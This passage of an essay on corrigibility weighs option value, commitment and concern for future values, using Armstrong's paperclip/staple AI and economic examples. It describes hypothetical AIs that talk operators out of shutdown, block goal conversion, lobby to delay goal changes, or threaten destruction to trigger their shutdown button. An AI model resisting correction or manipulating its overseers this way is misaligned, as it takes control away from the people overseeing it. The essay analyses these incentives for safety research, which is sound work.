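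But caution and vigilance are both defined by the user's real utility function. As Carey and Everitt point out, a designer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need to give it instructions. They suggest attainable utility preservation as a possible way to approximate caution without knowing exactly what the user values. The result would again depend on the choice of auxiliary goals. For example, an AI that had never practised with staples might think its shutdown harmless after D.

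### Assistants that maximise a user's influence

Some researchers have tried to preserve people's options without listing any goals. They build assistants that maximise a user's empowerment, which measures how much the user's actions influence later states. This approach is attractive because the assistant can help without working out what the user wants.

An AI that kept its operators' options open would have some reason to keep its off-switch working, because the switch gives them another way to make a difference. But if the operators had 5 bits of influence with the AI's help and 3 without it, the AI would have a reason to talk them out of pressing the switch. It also wouldn't avoid D, which gives the operators as much influence as B. Giving the options to people instead of the AI removes one motive for resisting correction, but the measure still doesn't take values into account.

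It also leaves open whose influence should count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, scored a point on reaching it, and then got a new goal. The assistant learned to help only the user. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment over the next three steps, while others inferred the user's goal and acted on it.

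Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
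| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants that maximised empowerment reduced the bystander's influence in between 27 and 56 per cent of layouts, although this was not their objective. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

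Assistants with more power to interfere did not always do more harm. An assistant that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the way. Yang and colleagues explain that an assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. This assumption happened to help the bystander, but it does not show concern for the bystander, whose empowerment was not part of the assistant's objective.

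These experiments don't test correction directly, since nobody tried to switch an assistant off or change its aims. The grid is tiny, and looking three steps ahead reveals little about options that matter later. But the bystander is in much the same position as a person whose values the AI's objective leaves out. The assistant reduces the bystander's options whenever doing so adds to the user's, even though it isn't hostile to the bystander.

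In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight, and acknowledge that their method does not determine whose influence should come first.

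## When flexible but destructive choices beat commitment

The assistants that hemmed in a bystander on Yang and colleagues' grid did so because it raised their score, which explains the choice but doesn't justify it. We can likewise ask both when an agent would pick Armstrong's option D and when it should. So far the natural alternative to D has been B, which is flexible and harmless. Option A is harmless but inflexible. If later choices are worth having, a flexible option might be better than A even if it causes some destruction.

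### Option D against a harmless commitment

When the AI's score includes a bonus for every open outcome, D beats A by 1 plus the size of that bonus.

An AI that counts only the paperclips it expects to get is harder to lure. If *p* is the chance that the operators convert it to staples, it expects 101(1 − *p*) paperclip points from D and a certain 100 from A. It therefore prefers D to A only if the bonus exceeds 101*p* − 1. It prefers B to A only if the bonus exceeds 100*p*, which is higher unless conversion is certain. At even odds, the threshold is 49.5 for D and 50 for B. Any bonus large enough to stop this AI from locking its shares when B is available would also make it choose D over A.

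Whether the AI *should* choose D depends on how good the results are by the standard it ends up with. Let *p* be the chance of a change, and treat the two scales as comparable. A is then worth 100(1 − *p*), because its paperclips are worth nothing to a staple maximiser. D is worth 101(1 − *p*) − 999,000*p*, so it is better than A only if *p* is below 1 in 999,001.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose a destructive option does better than a commitment by *g* if one standard turns out to apply, and worse by *L* if the other does. The destructive option is better when the chance of the second standard is below

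*g* / (*g* + *L*).

For D, *g* is 1 and *L* is 999,000, so the later choice hardly affects the result. Option C does the same damage and leaves no later choice, and it beats A when the chance of a change is below 1 in 1,000,001. D's flexibility raises that limit only to 1 in 999,001. The difference matters only to someone who thinks a change is almost impossible, and that person has little use for flexibility anyway.

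### Maximising the option premium

A designer could drop the arbitrary bonus and reward the AI for what a later choice is worth. A menu's option premium is its value with a later choice minus the value of the best single outcome the agent could commit to from the same menu. This premium depends on both standards, unlike the AI's own quasi-option value, which is zero because the AI cares only about paperclips.

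With a later choice, B is worth 100 whatever happens. Committing to its paperclip outcome would be worth 100(1 − *p*), and committing to its staple outcome 100*p*. The premium is the value lost under the better of these commitments, min(100*p*, 100(1 − *p*)). With D, the AI would lose 1,000*p* by committing to the paperclip outcome and 101(1 − *p*) by committing to the other, so the premium is min(1,000*p*, 101(1 − *p*)).

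| Chance of change | Total value of A | Total value of B | Total value of D | Premium of B | Premium of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 100 | about −99,800 | 10 | 90.9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | about −499,400 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | about −899,100 | 10 | 10.1 |

D has the larger premium whenever the chance of change is between 0 and 1. A has no premium, because it leaves nothing to choose. An AI that maximised the premium would rank D first and A last, even though D has by far the lowest total in every row.

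The premium does not reflect the destruction because it is the difference between a menu's value with a later choice and its value without one, and the destruction lowers both equally. Subtracting a million staple points from every outcome on a menu would leave its premium unchanged. D has exactly the same premium as a pleasant menu offering 101 paperclip points or 1,000 staple points.

Economists never meant such a quantity to be a goal. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes a "flexibility premium" on actions that leave room to use later information. Like the paper's notional tax on development, the premium corrects an estimate of value that leaves out later learning. At even odds, D has an uncorrected value of −499,500 and the correction is 50.5, so a planner who used the premium as a correction would still reject D.

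### A forest worth selling

Destroying something can be the right choice even for someone who gives full weight to what people will value later. Suppose a village council must decide tonight whether to sell a forest for logging or protect it permanently. The money would be worth 60 to later villagers whatever they came to want. The protected forest would be worth 100 to them if they loved forests and nothing if they didn't.

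If *r* is the chance that they will love forests, protection is worth 100*r* and the sale is worth 60, so the council should sell when *r* is below 0.6. The general rule gives the same limit, because the sale is worth 60 more than protection if people don't care for the forest and 40 less if they do, and 60/(60 + 40) is 0.6. At even odds, protection is worth 50, so the council should sell.

The council takes later villagers into account even when it sells, since their possible tastes are the only thing it considers. It needn't add anything for the flexibility of money, because the figure of 60 already reflects what villagers with either taste could buy. If prices doubled and the money were worth only 30 to them, they could still buy as many kinds of thing, but the council should sell only if *r* was below 0.3.

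Selling the forest and protecting it permanently are both commitments, and the choice between them matters only because the offer expires tonight. If the council can leave the trees standing and sell later for the same price, it will keep the forest if the villagers turn out to love it and sell it if they don't. Waiting is then worth 100*r* + 60(1 − *r*) = 60 + 40*r*, which beats both alternatives unless the council knows which taste will prevail. At even odds waiting is worth 80, so the council should sell tonight only if a delay would reduce this value by more than 20. If the chance that the villagers will love the forest is one in ten, a reduction of more than 4 is enough to justify the sale.

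Armstrong's B corresponds to the postponed sale. An agent that can choose B has little reason to ask whether D is better than A.

### When waiting does the damage

Leaving a forest alone for a year does it no harm, but pollution damage builds up while a government waits for more information. Fisher and Hanemann describe lakes in which nutrients from sewage feed algae. If a town diverts its wastewater too late, the algae decline slowly, and the trout may never come back because a less desirable fish has taken their place. They conclude that controlling pollution is the flexible choice. The town can go back to polluting if it later learns that the lake was safe or that people care little about it, but it may be unable to bring back the trout.

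But the town can't recover the cost of its treatment plant either. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies this tension. Someone who expects to learn more may want to emit less today to avoid lasting damage, or to invest less in pollution control to avoid buying equipment that proves unnecessary.

An example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) shows how the two considerations conflict. A society emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and 2 per cent of the accumulated stock disappears naturally each year. Ending emissions permanently has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. In ten years, because of changes in tastes and technology, the harm will settle permanently at either $10 or $30 a ton each year, with equal odds. Pindyck discounts the future at 4 per cent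 a year.

Acting now would cost the society $2 billion and prevent $2.5 billion of harm, so it is better than never acting by $0.5 billion. But the society can also wait ten years and end emissions only if the harm proves to be $30. Waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs, partly because the society may never have to pay them, but adds $1.243 billion in expected harm. The flexible choice is therefore better by $0.087 billion, even though it damages the environment and committing now would also have been worthwhile.

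The margin is small, and modest changes in the assumptions reverse it. If only 1 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year, the added harm from waiting rises to $1.492 billion and the society should act at once. It should also act at once if it could later abandon the policy and recover 90 per cent of the cost, because acting would then leave more room to change course.

Greater uncertainty can make waiting more attractive even if it includes a worse possible outcome. Suppose the harm per ton will be either nothing or $40, with the average still $20. Waiting is now better by $0.506 billion. If the harm proves high, the society ends its emissions after ten years under either plan. Later emissions differ between the plans only if the harm proves low, and then waiting has saved the society $2 billion it would have spent preventing something harmless. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

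Saphores and Carr reach a different result for uncertainty about the environment itself. When this uncertainty is small, they find no simple irreversibility effect, because the risk of lasting pollution favors acting early while the risk of wasted investment favors waiting. When it is large enough, they find that society should curb emissions immediately. Whether more uncertainty favors waiting or acting therefore depends on what is uncertain and how the pollutant accumulates.

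Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, report that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage. They re-examine this result for ecosystems with a tipping point, using an invasive species as their example, and suggest that people who disagree about environmental policy may be using different definitions of precaution. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, acknowledges that a tipping point we can't locate seems to favour early action, but asks how far to take that argument and whether, for example, countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions to their 1930 levels.

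An agent that only prefers to keep its options open can't settle such cases. Building the treatment plant uses money the town could spend on other things, but without the plant the town may lose the option of having a lake with trout. The town has to decide how much each loss would matter.

### Learning by developing

The case for waiting also assumes that information arrives by itself, but sometimes a planner has to destroy part of a resource to find out what the rest is worth. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, give the example of drilling for oil: the deeper a company drills, the more likely it is to find out whether there is any. Similarly, felling more trees reveals more about whether logging will wipe out a species.

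Earlier models by Miller and Lad and by Freeman implied that a planner who can learn only by developing should always develop at least a little. Freeman assumed that even a little development would reveal everything. Attanasi and Montesano instead let the chance of learning grow with the area developed.

The following figures are invented but follow their model. A planner has 100 hectares of forest, and each hectare she leaves standing costs her 1 in lost income now. In the second period, a standing hectare will be worth either 10 more or 20 less than a cleared one, with equal odds. Each hectare she clears now adds one percentage point to her chance of learning which it will be before she decides about the rest, so clearing 60 hectares gives her a 60 per cent chance.

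If she leaves the whole forest standing, she learns nothing. On average a standing hectare is worth less than a cleared one, so she clears everything in the second period and has lost 100 by waiting. Her best plan is to clear 60 hectares now and keep 40. She then has a 30 per cent chance of learning that the forest is valuable, in which case she gains 400 from the remaining trees. Compared with clearing everything at once, her expected gain is 0.3 × 400 − 40 = 80.

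Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the news will arrive without any clearing, and each hectare she clears adds half a percentage point. If clearing didn't affect that chance, she would keep all 100 hectares, for an expected gain of 150. Because it does, she clears 20 and expects to gain 160. Attanasi and Montesano call the extra 10 the testing value. Here testing leads her to clear 20 hectares she would otherwise have kept, whereas in the first case it led her to keep 40 she would otherwise have cleared. They also find that it can be best to clear nothing and go without the information, if preservation is cheap and its expected benefits are high enough.

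A destructive act can therefore be justified by the later choices it improves, and a planner who only tried to keep as much forest as possible would overlook this. But the argument works only if the test leaves something to decide about, and it is safer when the test is meant to reveal facts than when it is meant to reveal tastes. Drilling doesn't change how much oil is underground, but clearing most of a forest may change how much people want the rest. They may miss what was cleared, or they may get used to living without it, as Horowitz's people did when the quality of their environment fell.

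The same defence doesn't apply to D, because Armstrong's AI can find out what its operators want without destroying Staples United, and destroying it wouldn't help the AI find out.

### When nobody should trust the later chooser

These cases also assume that whoever makes the later choice will make it well. If they choose badly, a commitment like A can be better than even the harmless flexibility of B.

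Suppose there is a probability *a* that the operators come to want staples and convert the AI to staples, and a probability *h* that an intruder converts it while they still want paperclips. By the operators' standard, A is worth 100(1 − *a*), since it fails only if they change their minds, and B is worth 100(1 − *h*), since it fails only if the intruder gets in. A is therefore better whenever an unauthorised change is more likely than an authorised one. The risk of intrusion is also a reason to avoid D. Even if the operators were certain never to want staples, and cared about nothing but paperclips, D would be worth 101(1 − *h*) to them, against 100 for A, so they should prefer A once the chance of an intrusion passed 1 in 101.

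People sometimes see their later selves as intruders. In the mid-1950s the economist Robert Strotz described a person whose preferences change over time and whose earlier self tries to outmanoeuvre the later one. Nora's ten-year contract is an example. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) point out in *Temptation and Self-Control* that removing an option in Strotz's model never makes the person unambiguously better off, because what suits one self may not suit the other.

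Gul and Pesendorfer offer another explanation of why someone might want fewer options, in which preferences don't change at all. In the morning, a woman wants a vegetarian lunch, but she knows that she will crave a hamburger at noon. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the struggle. They represent the value of a menu *A* as

U(*A*) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum covers every dish on the menu. Here u measures how good a dish is when there is no temptation, and v measures how tempting it is. At noon she chooses the dish with the highest sum of the two. If she resists the most tempting dish, the difference in v is the cost of her self-control.

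Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and v is 0 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger. A restaurant with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one with only hamburgers is worth 4. A restaurant with both is worth 6, because she orders the vegetarian dish but resisting the hamburger lowers the value by 4. If v for the hamburger were 8, she would order the hamburger, and the restaurant with both would be worth only 4.

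The central axiom of this theory, Set Betweenness, requires the combination of two menus to rank no higher than the better one and no lower than the worse. Kreps's monotonicity requires the combination to rank at least as high as either. An agent that met both conditions would value every menu at the worth of its best option, with no gain from flexibility or loss from temptation.

Some evidence suggests that people avoid temptations they could withstand. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, gave laboratory participants a tedious task and the chance to read a story during it. Some preferred not to have the story available even though they expected to resist it.

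The difference between a craving and a change of values matters when someone proposes a commitment. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, the woman is clearly better off without the hamburger on the menu, since her preferences haven't changed and the craving only harms her. As a parent, Nora would not describe her wish to live in town as a craving. Treating it as a craving would mean deciding in advance that her present standard is the right one.

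### Limiting a later choice without removing it

Most models of temptation imply that people should remove every later choice. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a saver who has a reason to keep some. She expects to overspend, but also to learn more about her needs before she decides how much to save. Only she will know what she learns, so she can't write it into a contract.

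She divides her money between spending *c* now and saving *k* for later. Beforehand, she wants to maximise the average of θU(*c*) + W(*k*), where U and W are the utilities of spending and saving, and θ measures her need for the money now. When the time comes, she will instead maximise θU(*c*) + βW(*k*). The two goals differ only in the weight β on the future, which is below 1 if she is subject to temptation.

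Suppose she has 100, both utilities are logarithmic, and θ is equally likely to be 0.5 (an ordinary year) or 1.5 (an expensive one). By her earlier standard, she should spend 33.3 in an ordinary year and 60 in an expensive one. If β is 0.7 and she is free to choose any amount, she will spend 41.7 or 68.2 instead. The best single amount to commit to is 50, which is too much in an ordinary year and too little in an expensive one.

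She can do better than both by leaving herself two choices, 33.3 and 60. In an ordinary year she would like to spend a little more than 33.3, but 60 is so much more that she turns it down. She therefore follows the ideal plan in both kinds of year, with two options instead of thousands. This stops working if β falls below about 0.58, because she would then take the 60 even in an ordinary year. If β is one third or less, the temptation is too strong for any choice to be useful, and a single fixed amount is best.

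Real needs vary more smoothly, so a menu with well-placed gaps may not be available. Amador and colleagues prove that if her needs have an upper limit, the best menu always includes a minimum level of saving that binds when her needs are greatest. This is because a tempted self with need θ behaves like a disciplined self with need θ/β. Her spending might be justified if θ/β is within the possible range of needs, but above that range no need could justify it, so letting her spend that much serves no purpose by her earlier standard. The best minimum also affects some people whose θ/β is within the range.

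The next figures apply their result to a saver whose θ is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5.

| β, her weight on the future when she spends | Minimum saving out of 100 | How often the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 46.4 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50 | Always |

Amador and colleagues prove in general that stronger temptation raises the minimum. At 0.5 the saver loses all flexibility. But if her needs had no upper limit, it could be best to leave her completely free.

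A minimum is not always enough on its own. It is the whole of the best policy if and only if

(1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards the point at which the minimum begins to bind. Here f is the probability density of her needs and F(θ) is the probability that they are no greater than θ. In practice, high needs must not become rare too quickly. If β is 0.7, a 1 per cent rise in need may reduce the density by at most about 4.3 per cent. The evenly spread needs in the table meet this condition.

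To see where the condition comes from, suppose the saver forbids herself a short range of spending amounts in the middle of the menu. Whenever she would have chosen an amount in that range, she now chooses one of its edges. Moving to the lower edge reduces her overspending, while moving to the upper edge increases it. If needs near the bottom of the range are much more common than needs near the top, the gap does more good than harm. The saver with only two possible needs is an extreme example. A minimum saving of 40 would limit her spending to 60 in an expensive year but let her spend 41.7 in an ordinary one, so she does better with two permitted amounts.

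Other rules let the later chooser exceed the limit at a price. Banks commonly charge for early withdrawals from savings accounts, and many people still withdraw early because they suddenly need the cash. Ambrus and Egorov show that such penalties can be part of the best contract, even though they waste money from the saver's earlier point of view. Halac and Yared consider a chooser whose reasons somebody can check in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The chooser may do anything up to the threshold, or ask for an audit and then take whatever action the facts justify.

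These results support commitment better than the intruder example does, because they show how to limit a later choice without losing all its benefits. But the earlier self's standard still determines which menu counts as best. The saver keeps some flexibility only because her later self will know something that her earlier self would want to act on. Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to paternalism, in which one person cares about another but disagrees with their preferences, and suggest minimum-schooling laws as an example. The calculation is the same whether the later chooser is giving in to a craving or has a considered view, so we can't use it to decide whose preferences should prevail.

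For Armstrong's operators, the AI is the one with the wrong priorities before its conversion. Removing options C and D would follow the saver's method, but her task is easier because all her dangerous choices lie at one end of a single scale, where one minimum excludes them, whereas an AI's options differ in many ways at once.

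## How much concern for future values is needed, and in what form

A designer who can't list every dangerous option in advance can give the AI some concern for the goals it may later have, so that it rejects such options on its own. How much concern it needs depends on how much an option gains under the present goal and loses under the later one.

### The smallest sufficient weight

Suppose an AI divides its concern between two standards, with a share *w* for the later standard and 1 − *w* for the present one. An act gains *g* by the present standard and loses *L* by the later one. The AI refuses the act if *wL* is greater than (1 − *w*)*g*, which means

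*w* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

The same formula gives the minimum weight on future values, or the minimum probability of a change in values, that makes a destructive option worse than a commitment, because weights and probabilities enter the sum in the same way. Armstrong's option D earns the AI 1 more paperclip point than option B but leaves a later staple maximiser with 999,100 fewer points. The AI will therefore refuse D if it gives the staple maximiser's values any weight above 1 in 999,101.

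| Weight on the later standard | Largest loss the AI accepts for a gain of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 999,101 | 999,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 in 110 | 109 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 |

Armstrong asked only that the AI care a bit about staples, which is enough here because D destroys so much for so little gain. The required weight depends on the ratio of loss to gain, not on the size of the loss alone. If D earned 10,000 extra paperclip points for the same destruction, the AI would need a weight of almost 1 in 100 to refuse it.

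A small weight also permits moderate harms, which can add up. An AI that gives staples a weight of 1 in 100 refuses D, but it accepts any act that gains 1 paperclip point and loses 90 staple points. After 10,000 such acts, a staple maximiser would have lost 900,000 points, nearly as many as it would have lost from D. To prevent this, the designer has to decide how much staples should matter in ordinary choices, which is much harder than agreeing that they should matter a little.

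### A mixture of aims or a chance of changing them

The designer could build in this weight as a fixed mixture of aims. The AI would always value a paperclip point at 1 − *w* and a staple point at *w*, and would expect to use the same weights in its later choices. Alternatively, the AI could treat *w* as the probability that it will later have the staple goal, and expect a staple maximiser to make the later choices if that happens.

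The two AIs have almost the same threshold for refusing D. An AI with a fixed mixture and a small *w* would use its later choice to get paperclips under either option. B would give it 100 paperclip points and no staple points, while D would give it 101 paperclip points and −1,000,000 staple points, so it refuses D if *w* exceeds 1 in 1,000,001. The AI that expects a possible conversion has a slightly higher threshold, 1 in 999,101, because a staple maximiser would recover 1,000 of the staple points lost under D but gain only 100 under B.

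However, the two designs value flexibility very differently. An AI with a fixed mixture and a weight below one half values B exactly as much as A, since it would never switch to staples. It wouldn't give up a single paperclip to keep its shares exchangeable. It would also resist conversion, because a staple maximiser would exchange 100 paperclip points, worth 100(1 − *w*) to the mixture, for staples worth only 100*w*.

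The AI that treats *w* as a probability values A at 100(1 − *w*) and B at 100. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of conversion, it will give up as much as 1 paperclip point to keep the choice open. A fixed mixture can therefore protect Staples United from destruction without protecting the operators' ability to ask for staples later.

### A person as a collective of selves

People who expect to change face the same question about weights. Pettigrew answers it in a 2018 book draft, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, by treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self in charge. The present self uses its own beliefs about what each option will lead to, but it scores each possible life by a weighted average of how good that life is according to the selves who would live it.

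In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work would be worth 6 to her throughout her life. Police work is worth only 2 to her past and present selves, but police training tends to make people value conformity more, so it would be worth 18 to the officer she would become. She should join the police if she gives that later self a weight of more than one quarter. The threshold formula gives the same result, because conservation work is better by 4 on her present values and worse by 12 on her later ones, and 4/(4 + 12) is one quarter.

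Pettigrew thinks rationality alone puts few limits on the weights, but suggests reasons for choosing some over others. Following Parfit, Pettigrew says a person may give more weight to selves with whom they share more memories, beliefs and values. Past selves may also deserve weight if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Pettigrew compares them to a grandmother who gave up her own interests to educate her granddaughter. When the granddaughter decides whether to go to university, she can reasonably consider that her late grandmother wanted her to go. In the essay for Open for Debate, Pettigrew says that we must give our future selves some weight, but doesn't say how much.

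Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that a theory that leaves the weights so open gives little practical guidance. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity but expects to want the money back when he retires. Pettigrew would have him give his later self less weight, because its values are further from his current ones, and so make the commitment. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but expects to become charitable by the time she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory permits this too, so it doesn't settle what she should do.

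The preference for similar values is an especially poor guide for a corrigible AI. If its designers made a serious mistake, the goal they want to install afterwards may be very different from the one it has. An AI that gave less weight to goals less like its own would then care least about the most important corrections.

Pettigrew also gives less weight to a later self as its values become more extreme. This prevents Fernando's retired self from getting its way just by wanting the money more intensely. But if an AI's weight on staples fell in proportion to the number of staple points at risk, the AI would never have a stronger reason to refuse a more destructive option.

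The answer can also depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, a person is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. Not adopting her scores 1. Adopting her scores 2 if the description includes only that the person becomes Sophie's parent, but 0 if it also includes whether Sophie is an introvert, because the parent's attitude to having an introverted child changes with the evidence about Sophie. Pettigrew's solution is to describe everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about, which a designer can't do for an AI without knowing its later goals.

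### Which values count, and on what scale

Armstrong wanted the AI to care about every possible later goal, but the more goals it considers, the less weight each can have. Suppose it reserves 99 per cent of its concern for paperclips and divides the rest equally among its possible later goals. If D harmed only the staple goal, the AI would refuse D if it were considering up to about 10,000 later goals, but accept it if there were more. But D destroys most of the world, so it would harm many goals. The dilution matters more for things that only a few goals require.

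A complete list of goals would include both having more staples and having fewer, and under the second goal, D's destruction is a gain of about a million points. If the AI gives both goals the same weight, they roughly cancel out, and it chooses D for the extra paperclip point. The designer must therefore give more weight to goals that the operators are more likely to adopt, which requires some idea of what they want.

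Even with the right list of goals, the designer has to compare their scales. The threshold of 1 in 999,101 is based on treating a paperclip point and a staple point as worth the same. The zero-one rule, a common method, scores each goal's worst outcome 0 and its best 1. On Armstrong's figures, this makes a paperclip point worth 1/101, while D lowers the staple score by 0.999, so the weight needed to refuse D rises to about 1 in 102.

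The zero-one rule can also make D look better when D's effects haven't changed. Suppose the AI learns of another possible outcome, worth −1,000,000,000 staple points. That outcome now scores 0, so the loss from D shrinks to about a thousandth of the staple scale, and the AI needs a weight of 91 per cent to refuse D. Pettigrew rejects the rule for a similar reason. In his example, Michael keeps imagining more horrible tortures, and under the rule each new one raises the utility of a lemon ice cream to him, though he likes it no more than before.

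Pettigrew considers two other methods. The first, proposed by John Harsanyi, is to compare lives by imagining them from the inside, but Aneri may be unable to imagine valuing conformity as a police officer does. The second is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves, and use them to put the selves' values on a common scale. Aneri might say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as ever. But a full description of a life in which she eats either one also includes how much she has to conform, and her two selves value that differently. We can avoid this problem by describing only the ice cream, but then we have to assume that its value can be separated from the rest of her life.

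There may also be later values that nobody wants to count. Suppose an activist can either reform an oppressive society or learn to approve of the oppression. Reform would make the society worth 3 to each of her past, present and future selves. Without reform, it would be worth 1 to her past and present selves and 8 to a future self who approves. With equal weights, approving averages 10/3 and reforming averages 3. Pettigrew, who uses a similar case, finds this result monstrous and suggests giving no weight to morally impermissible values.

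A designer could avoid judging values by counting only goals that authorised operators install. This would exclude a thief's goals, but not a terrible goal that the operators came to want. To exclude that as well, the designer would have to make some present values permanent, which would limit what the operators could correct.

### The incentive to choose which values arrive

The activist does better under Pettigrew's averaging if she changes her values to suit the society, because her choice affects the standard later used to judge that choice. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) studies the same incentive in machines that learn their values from people.

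Armstrong imagines an agent that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and considers each equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. It has worked out that they will say cake. If it asks, it will bake a cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would even give something up to hear that cakes were right.

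To remove this incentive, Armstrong requires that no action the agent takes change the average weight it expects to give each value. An agent that knows the answer will be cake should value cake already. An agent can still learn something that changes its values, as long as it can't predict the direction of the change.

This condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can produce either cakes or deaths, three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. Cakes and deaths are equally likely to be right, so it expects to score 1.5 by producing the easier one. If a reliable source is going to tell it that the harder one is right, it expects to score only 1 if it listens, so it avoids the source. Its average weight on cakes is one half whether it listens or not, so it meets the original condition. Armstrong therefore requires the weights to stay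 balanced given any fact the agent might learn, including which task is easier. An agent that met this condition would gain nothing by manipulating its own values, but Armstrong doesn't know how to build one and suspects that the condition may be too strict to be useful.

The same incentive can override the concern for staples that made the AI reject D. Suppose the AI judges each result by whichever goal it has at the time, and weights the two goals by their actual probabilities. B is worth 100 whether or not the operators convert the AI. D is worth −999,000 if they do and 101 if they don't. If the AI can reduce the chance of conversion below 1 in 999,101, it does best to take D and then stop its operators from changing its goal.

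The AI must therefore be unable to reduce the weight on staples by its own actions. A designer could fix the weights in advance and have the AI judge each plan in two cases, one in which the operators want paperclips and one in which they want staples. Blocking the conversion would then be a loss in the staple case, because the operators wouldn't get what they want. With a small fixed weight on that case, the AI would choose B over D, prefer B to A, and leave the conversion mechanism alone. But the designer would also have to define what operators want in a way that the AI couldn't influence by persuading them to want something else.

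### Balancing one aim against another

Some researchers have instead tried to make an AI accept a new goal without caring about it beforehand. The simplest method is to make the old and new goals equally rewarding. In Holtman's car factory, the agent lobbied to delay the change of goal because it received less reward afterward. When Holtman raised the reward for each electric car made after the change from 1 to 2, the agent stopped lobbying. At 2.5, it began lobbying for an earlier change.

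Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for a shutdown button. An agent that gets too little utility for shutting down will accept some loss to prevent anyone from pressing the button, and one that gets too much will accept some loss to have it pressed. The second agent may do something harmful so that its operators want to shut it down. The designer would have to find the exact balance before starting the agent, and the balance would shift whenever the agent's prospects changed.

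Utility indifference, which Armstrong first proposed in 2010, has the agent calculate the balance itself. In Armstrong's 2015 version for changes of value, an agent with utility function *u* receives a new one, *v*, and from then on maximises

*v* − E(*v* if the change happens) + E(*u* if the change fails).

After the change, the expected values are constants, so they don't affect how the agent pursues *v*. Before the change, the first two terms cancel on average. The agent therefore expects as much utility from changing as from keeping *u*, and has no reason to prevent or encourage the change. The method requires a tiny chance that the signal for the change will fail, so that the agent can calculate what would happen if it kept *u*.

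For the same reason, the agent ignores what its actions will do to *v*. With option B, it expects 100 − 100 + 100 = 100 after conversion to staples. With D, it expects −999,000 + 999,000 + 101 = 101. It therefore takes D, even if almost certain that its operators will convert it. Armstrong accepts that such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug".

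Soares and colleagues gave the agent on the building site a version of utility indifference. The same cancellation explains why it would not give up anything to make its machinery obey the shutdown button. They find this hard to fix because two of their requirements conflict. They want the agent to pursue its original goal exactly as if nobody would press the button, but also to spend some effort making sure the button works on everything it builds.

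Soares and colleagues' version of indifference can also make an agent press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10, and the agent's compensation for a shutdown rises to match. Building the arm is therefore worth 10 to the agent. An agent that couldn't reach its button might get the same result by threatening to cause destruction after bad luck, so that its operators would press the button. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but they are less hopeful about fixing the neglect of sub-agents.

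### Other corrigible designs and option D

Holtman proposes a safety layer that designers can add to an AI's original utility function, and proves that the resulting agent meets all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button, including the one about sub-agents. The proof covers a large class of simulated worlds without hostile forces strong enough to break the safety features. The design improves on utility indifference because the agent has an incentive to protect the main parts of its safety layer.

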